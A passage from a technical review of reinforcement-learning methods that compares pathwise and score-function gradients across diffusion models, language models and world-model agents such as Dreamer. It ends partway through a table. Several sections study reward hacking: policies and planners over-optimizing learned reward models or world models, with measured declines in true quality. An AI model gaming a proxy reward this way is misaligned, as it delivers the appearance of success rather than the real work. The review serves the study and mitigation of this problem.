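*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRAKES, a method for such sequences. A discrete diffusion model typically starts with every position masked and fills positions in over many steps. DRAKES replaces the discrete choice at each step with a Gumbel-softmax blend at a low temperature, so the reward's gradient can pass back through the whole trajectory, as in reward backpropagation for images. Wang and colleagues applied the method to DNA meant to make genes more active, and to protein sequences meant to be stable and fold into a given shape.

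They expected the generator to exploit flaws in the reward model, so they added a KL penalty with strength α. If the generator could represent any distribution, training would give each sequence a probability proportional to

exp(reward/α) × probability under the original model

A sequence that the original model considers nearly impossible therefore needs a very high reward to become likely.

Zekri and Boullé (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods*, developed SEPO, a score-function alternative to DRAKES. They object that DRAKES needs a differentiable reward and uses a lot of memory at scale. Their diffusion model estimates how probable a sequence is relative to neighbouring sequences, which differ from it at one position. SEPO weights the gradients of these estimates by the reward and, like PPO, limits each update. It needs extra computation to draw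 the samples it uses to estimate the probabilities of neighbouring sequences.

The comparison used DNA sequences of 200 letters. In the table below, a learned model held out from training predicts how strongly each sequence activates genes. "Accessible" is the share of sequences that the machinery of a human liver cell line could reach, according to a separate classifier. The last column measures how closely the frequencies of three-letter strings match those in the dataset. The results are averages over three runs.

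| Method | Predicted activity | Accessible | Three-letter correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.061 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.887 |
| DRAKES without the KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.307 |
| SEPO | 7.55 | 99.5% | 0.500 |
| SEPO with extra sampling steps | 7.64 | 99.9% | 0.638 |

Removing the KL penalty from DRAKES raised predicted activity but lowered both other measures, as expected from over-optimization. SEPO reached the highest activity without the pathwise gradient, but its sequences resembled the dataset less than those from DRAKES with the penalty. Zekri and Boullé argue that three-letter frequencies indicate little about function. The results show that a score-function method can compete even where blends are convenient. They don't isolate the effect of the gradient, because SEPO treats the KL penalty as optional and the methods therefore differ in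 how strongly they keep the generator near its starting point. The activity scores also came from learned models, and none of these figures was measured in a laboratory.

Because SEPO doesn't need the reward's gradient, it also works on ordinary text. Zekri and Boullé used it to fine-tune a discrete diffusion language model with a reward model fitted to human preferences. In comparisons on 153 prompts, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fine-tuned models' answers beat the original's 64% to 76% of the time, depending on the version and the number of denoising steps.

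### The value-gradient hypothesis

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that PPO and GRPO are closer to pathwise training than they look. To explain how GRPO can assign credit across a long text without a critic, they propose that the backward pass through the policy already carries an approximate value gradient, which is the slope of expected future reward with respect to the network's internal state.

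The first part of the argument replaces text generation with a continuous process. It assumes that:

- the policy, the transitions between states and the reward are all differentiable;
- each action is a mean plus noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the policy's weights;
- the advantages are fixed numbers, and PPO's limits on the update are inactive.

Under these assumptions, the score-function and pathwise updates have the same average. The proof uses the same integration by parts as the earlier Gaussian case.

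The second part returns to real language models. When GRPO computes its gradient, the backward pass can travel from a later token to the network's state at an earlier position through attention, the mechanism by which the network reads earlier positions. It treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so it misses the effect of the state on which token the model chose. Asadulaev and colleagues derive an upper bound on the missing part at each position:

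C √(H / log V)

Here H is the entropy of the token choice, V is the vocabulary size and C is a constant that depends on the network. They argue that the missing part is usually small, because a pretrained model's entropy is fairly low for most tokens.

The three-token example exposes a gap in this argument. The two reward models f₁ and f₂ give the same rewards to real tokens, so GRPO's average update points in the same direction for both, proportional to 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10. The gradient through a blend is −0.05, −0.03 and 0.08 for f₂. Since GRPO makes the same update for each model, it can't approximate the slopes of both. The assumptions of the continuous version rule this case out. One can sample a token by adding Gumbel noise to the logits and picking the largest, but the reward then jumps whenever the chosen token changes, so it isn't differentiable.

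Low entropy doesn't close the gap either. The network affects the reward only through the tokens it chooses. If A's probability were 0.98, the exact derivative for its logit would be only 0.0196, so a missing part that is small in absolute terms could still be most of the gradient.

The hypothesis does describe how credit can spread through a transformer. A reward for the final answer can change the computation at much earlier positions, because attention connects them. But GRPO backpropagates the gradient of the sampled tokens' log-probabilities, multiplied by a number computed from the reward. It doesn't use the reward model's own gradient, so an error in the reward model can affect training only if it makes the score wrong.

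Their experiment doesn't test the disputed case. They took 20 checkpoints from the pretraining of the language model OLMo-2 1B and trained each one with GRPO to copy a label (A, B, C or D) from the prompt. The reward was the probability the model gave to the right label, which is differentiable without any relaxation and, like f₁, linear in the probabilities. A predictor that combined the estimated gradient signal with the room for improvement had a rank correlation of about 0.60 with the actual gain. This helps show when to start reinforcement learning on this task, but not whether the approximation holds for long texts scored by a reward model.

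### Training with soft tokens

In "soft thinking", a language model feeds a probability-weighted blend of embeddings, called a soft token, back into itself at each reasoning step. It then writes the final answer in ordinary tokens. Butt and colleagues point out that this makes the reasoning a deterministic, differentiable function of the prompt, so pathwise training is possible in principle.

They chose a score-function method anyway, because of the memory cost. They add Gaussian noise to each soft token, which gives the noisy vector h̃ a probability density around the noiseless blend h. Its log-density is

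−‖h̃ − h‖² / 2σ² + constant

where σ sets the amount of noise. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of this expression by a reward from a program that checks the final answer. The method can train hundreds of soft tokens, far more than Coconut's six. On mathematics problems, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, it matched ordinary training on the first attempt and solved more problems on average within 32 attempts. The best results came from training with soft tokens and then reasoning in ordinary ones.

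Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SofT-GRPO*, add Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities instead. They argue that noise on the embeddings makes it unclear which token's probability to credit. Compared with ordinary GRPO, their method raised average accuracy by 0.13 percentage points with one attempt and by 2.19 points with 32. Its loss multiplies the log-density of the noisy values by an advantage, so the update is still a score-function one, although Asadulaev and colleagues cite the method as an example of backpropagation through time replacing reinforcement learning. The "Gumbel reparameterization" in the paper's full title provides a probability for the soft token, as *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) also explains, and does not carry a reward gradient.

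Later work mostly keeps this design. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports that unconstrained Gumbel noise makes training unstable and proposes changes to exploration. *Soft Spatial Reasoning* (2026) comes slightly closer to pathwise training, because gradients from later reasoning steps also reach the part of the network that sets the temperature of earlier blends, but the reward still enters through GRPO as a number. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) uses soft tokens only in supervised training, where the correct reasoning is already known.

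### A language model with a continuous path

*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) trains a language model with true pathwise updates. Its method, CFRL, starts from ELF, a model that generates text much as a diffusion model generates an image. ELF begins with noise at every position, refines all the embeddings together over several steps and chooses tokens only at the end, so every step before the last is differentiable.

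The last step and the reward still have no useful gradient, because a program checks whether the written answer is correct. Han and colleagues therefore train a critic to predict, from partly refined embeddings, the probability that the answer will pass. For each update, the model runs to an intermediate step without tracking gradients, then takes one step with gradients tracked. Training then updates the model by following the critic's gradient. This is a stochastic value gradient, as in the SVG algorithms for robots.

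CFRL also avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, at least at the start, because the critic learns from the same kind of unfinished embeddings that it later scores. The critic trains on newly generated and checked answers after every policy update to keep up as the policy changes. If its ability to tell successes from failures drops below a set level, it receives extra training. Han and colleagues also have the critic make a prediction at every position before averaging the predictions, so each position receives its own gradient.

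They tested CFRL on four tasks: two kinds of arithmetic puzzle, Sudoku, and a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars. It improved the model on all four and outperformed other methods of the same type. They believe this is the first reliable improvement in a continuous language model's reasoning through pathwise reinforcement learning. Unlike in the GRADE experiment, a program checked the answers, so the policy could not raise its test results by exploiting the critic's errors.

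## What happens when an actor is trained inside a learned world model?

An actor inside a learned world model learns from predicted trajectories instead of real ones. Because the world model is a neural network, the gradient of the predicted return can flow back through every step of a trajectory to the actor. Training this way needs little real data, but over long trajectories the gradient can become too noisy to use. The actor can also find behaviour that succeeds only in the model, as can search methods that use no gradient.

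### One training step of Dreamer

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer, which controls simulated robots using only camera images. An encoder compresses the images and past actions into a list of numbers called a state. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward predictor estimates the reward in each state. These three networks form the world model. Dreamer also has an actor and a critic.

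The actor's training step has four parts:

1. The encoder turns recorded images from the robot into states. Every imagined trajectory starts from one of these.
2. The actor draws an action, using the same tanh formula as SAC, and the transition model predicts the next state. This repeats for a fixed number of steps.
3. The reward predictor scores the imagined states, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond the last one.
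4. Backpropagation computes how each of the actor's weights affects the total, and training changes those weights to raise it. The world model's weights stay fixed.

The critic trains on the same imagined trajectories. The robot then acts in its real environment (here a physics simulator), and the world model trains on the new recordings.

The total in step 3 blends predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

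Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is a predicted reward, v is the critic and γ is the discount. With λ = 0, the return combines a single predicted reward with the critic's estimate for the next state. With λ = 1, it sums the predicted rewards along the trajectory and uses the critic only for the final state. DreamerV2, the next version, sets λ to 0.95.

Dreamer's critic takes only the state as input, like PPO's, but Dreamer can still train its actor by gradients through the critic. The action changes the next state that the world model predicts, so gradients can pass from the critic's value back through that state to the action. DDPG and SAC have no world model, so they need a critic that also takes the action as input, and they use its gradient at a single time step.

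On 20 control tasks, Dreamer reached an average score of 823 after 5 million environment steps. D4PG, a descendant of DDPG, reached 786 after 100 million steps. PlaNet, an earlier agent with the same kind of world model, reached 332. It searched for actions at every step instead of training an actor.

### A product of Jacobians

The gradient's route through the model explains both its efficiency and its main weakness. A small change in the imagined state sᵢ affects the next state directly and also through the actor's choice of action aᵢ. The combined effect is a matrix, the Jacobian of one step:

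Aᵢ = ∂sᵢ₊₁/∂sᵢ + ∂sᵢ₊₁/∂aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂sᵢ

If the trajectory has h steps, the critic's value at its end has this gradient with respect to the actor's weights:

∇v(sₕ) = Σᵢ ∂v/∂sₕ · Aₕ₋₁ ··· Aᵢ₊₂ Aᵢ₊₁ · ∂sᵢ₊₁/∂aᵢ · ∇aᵢ, for i = 0 to h − 1

In each term, ∇aᵢ is the effect of the weights on one action with its state held fixed, and the Jacobians carry that effect forward to the end. Each predicted reward adds a similar sum.

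In the earlier robot arm example, the torque is k times the remaining angle and each newton-metre moves the joint by 0.1 radians, so one step turns a remaining angle e into (1 − 0.1k)e. With k = 5, every step halves the angle, so a change in the starting angle has almost no effect 15 steps later. With k = 25, the arm overshoots and every step multiplies the angle by −1.5. If the motor has no limit, a small change in the starting angle grows by a factor of 1.5¹⁵, or about 438, over 15 steps, the length of DreamerV2's imagined trajectories. The gradient contains the same factor, which would be about 640 million over 50 steps.

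*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces failures in several fields to this product of Jacobians. If the Jacobians typically stretch changes in some direction, the gradient grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens in chaotic systems, where almost identical starting states lead to very different outcomes. Simulated bodies that collide with each other or the ground are often chaotic.

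Their main test used a simulated four-legged ant with a random policy. With the randomness fixed, the loss (the quantity training minimizes) changed smoothly with the policy's weights over a few steps but very erratically over many. Averaging over the policy's random actions made the loss look smooth, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps, because each sampled gradient comes from one erratic trajectory.

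Averaging more trajectories reduces the noise in the gradient, but the number needed grows rapidly with trajectory length. If the gradient from one 15-step trajectory has a standard deviation of 438, it takes about 190,000 trajectories to reduce the standard error of the average to 1. If the standard deviation keeps growing at the same rate per step, 30-step trajectories would need about 37 billion.

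Chaos can also depend on where the system starts. In another test, Metz and colleagues differentiated the energy of a box of packed disks with respect to the size of the smaller disks. Earlier work had done this successfully by starting from nearly stable packings. When the disks started in random arrangements, slight changes led to entirely different packings, and the gradients became unreliable.

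The score-function estimate avoids the product because it never differentiates the dynamics. Suh and colleagues prove that, for a given bound on the return, the variance of this estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times the number of action dimensions. They also found that for a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, the pathwise estimate became noisier than the score-function estimate as the trajectory grew longer.

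Another experiment optimized a 200-step sequence of forces with which one block pushes another. The simulator modeled contact as a spring. The pathwise estimate did better than the score-function estimate when the spring was soft, but worse when it was 100 times as stiff. In a tennis-like game, policies trained with the pathwise estimate still missed many balls, while score-function training and a mixture of the two succeeded.

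These simulators supply exact derivatives, so the failures don't come from errors in a learned model. An accurate world model would have the same failures, because a model that predicts a chaotic system well has to be just as sensitive to small changes as the system is.

### Short horizons that end in a critic

The usual remedy is to stop the trajectory early and let a critic estimate the rest. SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic) does this in a differentiable simulator, much as Dreamer does in a learned model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ABPT*, write its gradient as

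Σₖ γᵏ ∇r(sₜ₊ₖ) + γᴺ ∇v(sₜ₊ₙ), for k = 0 to N − 1

where N is the number of simulated steps. A large N relies on the derivatives of the dynamics, and a small N relies on the slope of the critic. With no simulated steps and a critic that rates actions, this becomes the update that DDPG uses. In the first Dreamer's tests, adding the critic made performance much less sensitive to the length of the imagined trajectories.

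Shortening the horizon reduces noise, which Onoda and colleagues found to be the main obstacle on standard robot tasks. A shorter horizon doesn't help when part of the reward has no slope. Li and colleagues study this problem in drone racing, where one reward depends smoothly on the distance to the next gate and another is a fixed bonus for flying through it.

Suppose the bonus is 10 points, and moving the drone's path 0.1 metres towards the gate's centre raises its chance of passing through from 0.5 to 0.6. The expected bonus rises by 10 points per metre. But in almost every simulated flight, a slight change of path leaves the outcome the same, so the bonus contributes a gradient of zero. This is the earlier step-function problem, except that the jump is in the reward and the physics is smooth. Backpropagation therefore teaches the drone to approach the gate without teaching it to pass through.

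ABPT averages two objectives, SHAC's return over N steps and the critic's value at the first state with no simulated steps. The critic learns from all rewards, including the bonus. Since it predicts an average over many flights, it can have a slope where the bonus has none.

Li and colleagues compared four methods on simulated quadrotors, with five runs each. PPO had the lowest final reward on hovering and tracking, where the whole reward is differentiable. Plain backpropagation had the lowest on racing. SHAC did better there because its critic includes bonuses beyond the horizon, but it still finished far behind PPO. ABPT reached the highest final reward on all four tasks, though it learned no faster than PPO on racing.

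The racing result doesn't show how much the extra critic term contributed, because ABPT also adds an entropy bonus and starts its trajectories from previously visited states. Li and colleagues also wrote their own versions of SHAC and plain backpropagation. Still, one would expect the reversal between hovering and racing if a missing reward gradient were the main problem.

In Dreamer, a neural network predicts the reward, so even a fixed bonus would have a slope. That slope would be only as accurate as the network's fit near the edge of the gate.

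### From the model's slope to sampled actions

Later versions of Dreamer rely less on gradients through the model, starting with discrete actions. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, introduced DreamerV2 with an actor objective that can mix both estimates. At each imagined step, the actor maximizes

ρ log p(a|s) · (R − v(s)) + (1 − ρ)R

plus an entropy bonus. In the first part, training treats R − v(s) as a fixed number, so this is REINFORCE with the critic as a baseline. In the second part, the gradient passes through R and the world model. For discrete actions and states, DreamerV2 uses the straight-through estimate.

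Hafner and colleagues expected the actor to learn faster at first with the gradient through the model, but to reach a better final policy with REINFORCE because its gradient estimate is unbiased. In practice, REINFORCE alone worked substantially better on Atari games, where actions are button presses, while the gradient through the model worked substantially better on continuous control.

Hafner and colleagues also tested a slightly earlier version, which mixed the two estimates, on 55 Atari games. Removing REINFORCE made results worse on 44 games and better on 5. The median score, where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional player, fell from 1.64 to 0.69. Removing the straight-through estimate had a much smaller effect, making results worse on 24 games and better on 18. They suspect that the straight-through estimate does worse alone because it is biased. The experiment supports this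 but doesn't separate that bias from errors in the world model's slopes.

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) kept the same division for the first version of DreamerV3, but a later revision uses REINFORCE for continuous actions too. Dreamer 4, which plays Minecraft, has no continuous actions because it sorts mouse movements into 121 classes.

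| Version | Discrete actions | Continuous actions | Reason or evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, 2019 | Straight-through | Gradient through the model | Makes efficient use of the model's derivatives |
| DreamerV2, 2020 | REINFORCE | Gradient through the model | Each worked substantially better on its kind of task |
| DreamerV3, January 2023 | REINFORCE | Gradient through the model | Follows DreamerV2 |
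| Dreamer 4, 2025 | Sign of the advantage | None | Makes it unnecessary to rescale returns across tasks |

Hafner and colleagues used the sign of the advantage in Dreamer 4 so that tasks with large and small returns would count equally, not to avoid chaotic gradients or exploitation. Their comparison of agents tests imagination training against copying human play and does not compare gradient estimates. A pathwise update would also have required a lot of computation, because the model runs a network with 1.6 billion parameters four times for every imagined frame.

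When Dreamer trains its actor with REINFORCE, it still weights imagined actions by imagined returns rather than measured reward. As with a reward model, both REINFORCE and backpropagation through the world model can push the actor towards behaviour whose return the model overestimates.

### Three learned networks to exploit

The predicted return depends on the transition model, the reward predictor and the critic, and an error in any of them can mislead the actor. Errors can also combine, because a wrong transition may lead to a state unlike any in the data, where the reward predictor and critic are unreliable too. The critic is then trained on these imagined returns, so their errors enter its later estimates.

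The product of Jacobians scales prediction errors as well as gradients. Suppose the transition model misplaces the arm by 0.001 radians at every step, always in the same direction. With the steady controller (k = 5), the total error after 15 steps is about 0.002 radians. With the overshooting controller (k = 25), it is about 0.18 radians, more than half of the 0.3 radians the arm has to travel.

In *World Models* (2018), an early and well-known example, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller inside a learned model of a shooting game in which the player survives by dodging fireballs. They used an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the controller and moves towards those that score well, so no gradient passed through the model. The controller learned movements that kept the model's monsters from ever firing, but these movements failed in the real game. Making the model's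 predictions more random made this flaw harder to exploit and improved scores in the real game, up to a point.

Dreamer limits such exploitation by starting imagined trajectories from real states and keeping them short, so they have little time to drift away from the data. The agent also keeps acting in the real environment, and the new data correct the transition model and reward predictor in the states the actor has started to visit. Both protections matter because the actor trains on far more imagined than real experience. On Atari, DreamerV2 learned from 468 billion imagined states, nearly 10,000 times the number of real observations.

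Dreamer 4 learns only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, so it gets no correction from new data. Even so, training in imagination made it perform better in the real game than a policy that only copied the recordings. It obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 episodes and a diamond in 0.7%, making it the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the game.

The actor probably benefited from a KL penalty, which kept it close to the policy that copied human play, and from an unusually accurate world model. A person playing inside that model completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. An offline actor can therefore gain real skill from a frozen world model, at least while it stays near recorded behaviour.

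### Plans that work only in the model

Planning shows exploitation of the world model more directly than training an actor does, because a planner optimizes one sequence of actions for the current situation and isn't constrained by weights shared across situations. In this respect it resembles searching for designs on a frozen model.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra et al., 2025) compared two planners on DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a pretrained network extracts from images. Both search for actions that minimize the distance between the predicted final state and a goal image. One backpropagates that distance through the model to adjust the actions. The other, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples many action sequences, keeps the best and draws new ones near them.

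Agrawal and colleagues measure exploitation as the gap between the real distance to the goal after the plan is carried out and the distance the model predicts. On 50 maze problems, gradient-based planning steadily reduced the predicted distance but not the real one, so the gap grew. The cross-entropy method (CEM) had practically no gap. They suggest two explanations. Gradient steps may lead more easily to states outside the training data, and training a model to predict the next state does nothing to make its gradients smooth.

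They tried a remedy for each. The first runs the gradient-based plans in a simulator and retrains the model on the resulting trajectories. The second trains the model on recorded trajectories after slightly altering the actions and states in the direction that most increases its prediction error, as in the fast gradient sign method. The second remedy made the planning objective smoother on a block-pushing task, and with it gradient-based planning matched or beat CEM across their tasks in a tenth of the time. The first made almost no difference to smoothness and didn't improve gradient-based planning. Retraining on the planner's own trajectories was therefore not enough in these tests, which suggests that the model's gradients were part of the problem.

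A planner can also avoid using some of the model's gradients. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes GRASP, which adjusts the intermediate states as well as the actions. It blocks gradients with respect to the states that enter the model but keeps those with respect to the actions. The optimizer then can't exploit adversarial directions in the state, and no gradient passes through a long chain of steps.

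CEM's apparent robustness doesn't extend to every task. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed a planner's current plan after every round of search. On Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, CEM's success rate with DINO-WM peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

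This happens because CEM selects sequences by their predicted cost, keeping the lowest 30 out of 300 in each round. Some of those 30 are good, but others rank highly only because the model underestimates their cost, and a longer search finds more of these.

Tian and colleagues counted the problems that a planner solved in some round but its final plan failed to solve. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, six of which are shown in the table. The planners included MPPI, another sampling method.

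| Planner and task | Share of solved problems lost | Problems lost | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI on Wall | 68% | 75 of 111 | DINO-WM |
| CEM on Wall | 52% | 64 of 122 | DINO-WM |
| CEM on Reacher | 47% | 64 of 137 | LeWM |
| CEM on Cube | 16% | 25 of 152 | LeWM |
| CEM on TwoRoom | 7% | 12 of 165 | LeWM |
| CEM on PointMaze | 0% | 0 of 50 | DINO-WM |

The last row helps reconcile the two studies. Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap on PointMaze with DINO-WM, and Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost no problems there, though this robustness didn't extend to Wall or Reacher. Tian and colleagues didn't run a gradient-based planner in this comparison, so their results show that sampling can exploit a world model, but not whether it does so as fast as following the gradient.

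The model's predictions were almost no help in identifying failed plans. On Wall, the predicted cost distinguished them from successful plans about as well as chance. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37% but made no difference on Cube, where the model mispredicted unusual combinations of ordinary actions.

Checking the planned actions against the predicted states worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer, from two consecutive states, the sum of the five actions between them. During planning, they added a penalty when the planned actions didn't match the sum the network inferred from the predicted states. This raised the final success rate of CEM on Wall from 39% to 76%, with little extra computation. It also raised success on Cube from 70% to 81% when the planner could observe the real outcome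 and search again.

On Wall, the exploited error came from the training data, in which some recorded positions did not match the images. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82%.

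## Do pathwise updates exploit a learned reward more than score-function updates do?

Pathwise updates usually raise a learned score much faster than score-function updates do, so they also exploit its errors sooner. The few direct comparisons don't show that pathwise updates do more harm at the same score.

Pathwise and score-function updates can differ in how fast they exploit a learned reward, how severely they do so, and what kind of exploit they find. Speed is how many steps or how much computation training takes before true quality starts to fall. Severity is how much true quality the policy has lost at a given learned score or distance from its starting point. The kind of exploit matters because people can notice oversaturated colours but not a faint pattern that only the evaluator responds to. If two methods produce the same bad images but one takes a tenth of the time, they differ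 only in speed, and engineers can compensate by stopping the faster one sooner.

### What one sample reveals

The case against pathwise updates is that they learn more from each sample, including more of the learned reward's errors. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, 9,900 small wrong slopes added up to a large error. A single pathwise sample contains all of those slopes, whereas a score-function sample provides only one number.

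Pathwise and score-function gradient estimates have the same average on a smooth evaluator, so score-function training moves the policy in the same harmful direction, with added noise. Suppose a Gaussian policy draws the 10,000 pixels of an image and the evaluator's slope for each is 0.01 or −0.01, so the gradient has length 1. The pathwise estimate equals this gradient on every sample. The score-function estimate from one sample, with the mean score as a baseline, is the gradient plus a random error about 100 times as long. These errors partly cancel over a run. The random part of the policy's movement is about as long as the part that follows the gradient after 10,000 samples, and about a tenth as long after a million.

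After 10,000 samples, the score-function policy has, on average, the same learned score and true quality as a pathwise policy that took the same number of steps at the same learning rate. But its KL divergence from the starting policy is twice as large, because KL for these policies is proportional to the squared distance between their means, and random movement adds to that distance. The two policies exploit the learned reward equally when compared at the same learned score, but at the same KL divergence the pathwise policy would appear to exploit it more, simply because none of its movement was random.

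Real evaluators are nonlinear, so pathwise and score-function updates could differ in how much they exploit a learned reward. Pathwise policies are often less random, so they average out less of the narrow error in the evaluator's slope, as in the ripple example.

### Over-optimization in language models

The clearest evidence that training can over-optimize a learned reward without using its gradient comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, then used PPO to train a language model against a frozen proxy.

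They also tested best-of-n sampling, which samples n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This method uses no gradient and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

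PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the PPO formula, all of the improvement is gone when the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the factor is 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so the paper advises against using KL to compare different methods. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. PPO had the larger gap between the two scores at first but reached a higher peak gold score. This suggests that the proxy's errors matter more than the optimization method, although neither method was pathwise.

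The shape of the curve also depends on those errors. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, selecting answers with a proxy score 1 point higher would still raise the expected gold score by 0.5. The fall in gold score therefore needs another explanation, such as errors that grow as outputs become more extreme. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case. A proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere ranks all outputs correctly and causes no decline.

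*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. It criticizes later research for rarely examining how far a policy can safely move with a given amount of data.

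Policies can still exploit more capable reward models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333, with the logged KL divergence still below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had fallen by 0.43, and the answers contained more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average.

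### Over-optimization in image generators

Score-function training also damages images. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models. One reward, OCR, measured whether a text-recognition program could read the requested words in the image. The other, GenEval, checked whether the requested objects appeared in the right number, colour and position. The table shows the trained score, the score from HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, and a measure of how much images for the same prompt differ.

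| Reward and method | Trained score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | OCR 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR, plain GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| OCR, GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR, GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval, plain GRPO | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

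Plain GRPO raised both trained scores, OCR and GenEval, but lowered HPSv3 and diversity. The pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and ripples beside sharp edges. The trained scores measure only part of what makes a picture good. A picture can contain the right words and still look bad, so the damage doesn't have to come from errors in the evaluator.

He and colleagues also point out that GRPO can amplify very small errors, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Two images that score 0.300 and 0.302 therefore get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two that score 0.2 and 0.4. If the difference of 0.002 is an error in the reward model, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would a real difference of 0.2. Removing this division when training on OCR raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and hardly changed the trained score, so the division accounted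 for only a little of the damage.

### A KL penalty mostly buys time

In the GARDO experiments, HPSv3 and diversity stayed close to the original model's values or rose above them when training included a KL penalty. This may not mean the penalty solves the problem, because the runs were compared at an equal number of steps and the trained scores were lower with the penalty. Plain GRPO might have done just as little damage when its GenEval score was 0.81.

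Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared runs at similar reward instead. They trained image generators with PPO, using a critic that reads the noisy intermediate images. They found that the KL penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards. Their judgement of hacking is qualitative, but it agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early would. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

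GARDO did change the trade-off, matching plain GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 with much less damage. It applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that rank much higher on the trained reward than on two other reward models. It also updates the reference model during training and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. An ordinary KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved from the original model. The two extra reward models add information about whether the change is an improvement.

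When Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval alone, the generator simplified scenes and left out backgrounds. Adding a preference model's score to the reward made the scenes richer and delayed the reward hacking, but it returned with enough further training.

These results also mean that if only one run has a KL penalty, comparing two estimators after the same number of steps mostly measures the effect of the penalty.

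### Few studies compare the two directly

A fair comparison would train the same generator against the same reward model, once with each kind of update, and then measure true quality at the same learned reward. Only two studies come close to this.

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with AlignProp, a pathwise method, and DDPO, a score-function method. At an aesthetic score of about 7, both methods produced images that were noticeably uniform in style, background and sunlight. Zhang and colleagues say that score-function methods are somewhat less prone to over-optimization but need more samples. However, in discussing their results they mainly compare both methods with their own, TDPO, and they measure quality with other reward models rather than human ratings.

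Their most useful result for this question compares two versions of DDPO, one that updated the generator twice per round of sampling and one that updated it 100 times. The second learned faster but also over-optimized more, even when they plotted the outside score against the trained score. The severity of over-optimization can therefore vary between versions of the same score-function method, so a difference between AlignProp and DDPO could also come from such settings rather than from the reward gradient.

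The comparison by Shen and colleagues on FLUX.1-dev is more informative because it used human raters. DanceGRPO ended with almost the same score on the training reward, HPSv2.1, as the two pathwise methods reported earlier.

| Model | Type of update | HPSv2.1 | GenEval | Excellent aesthetics | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
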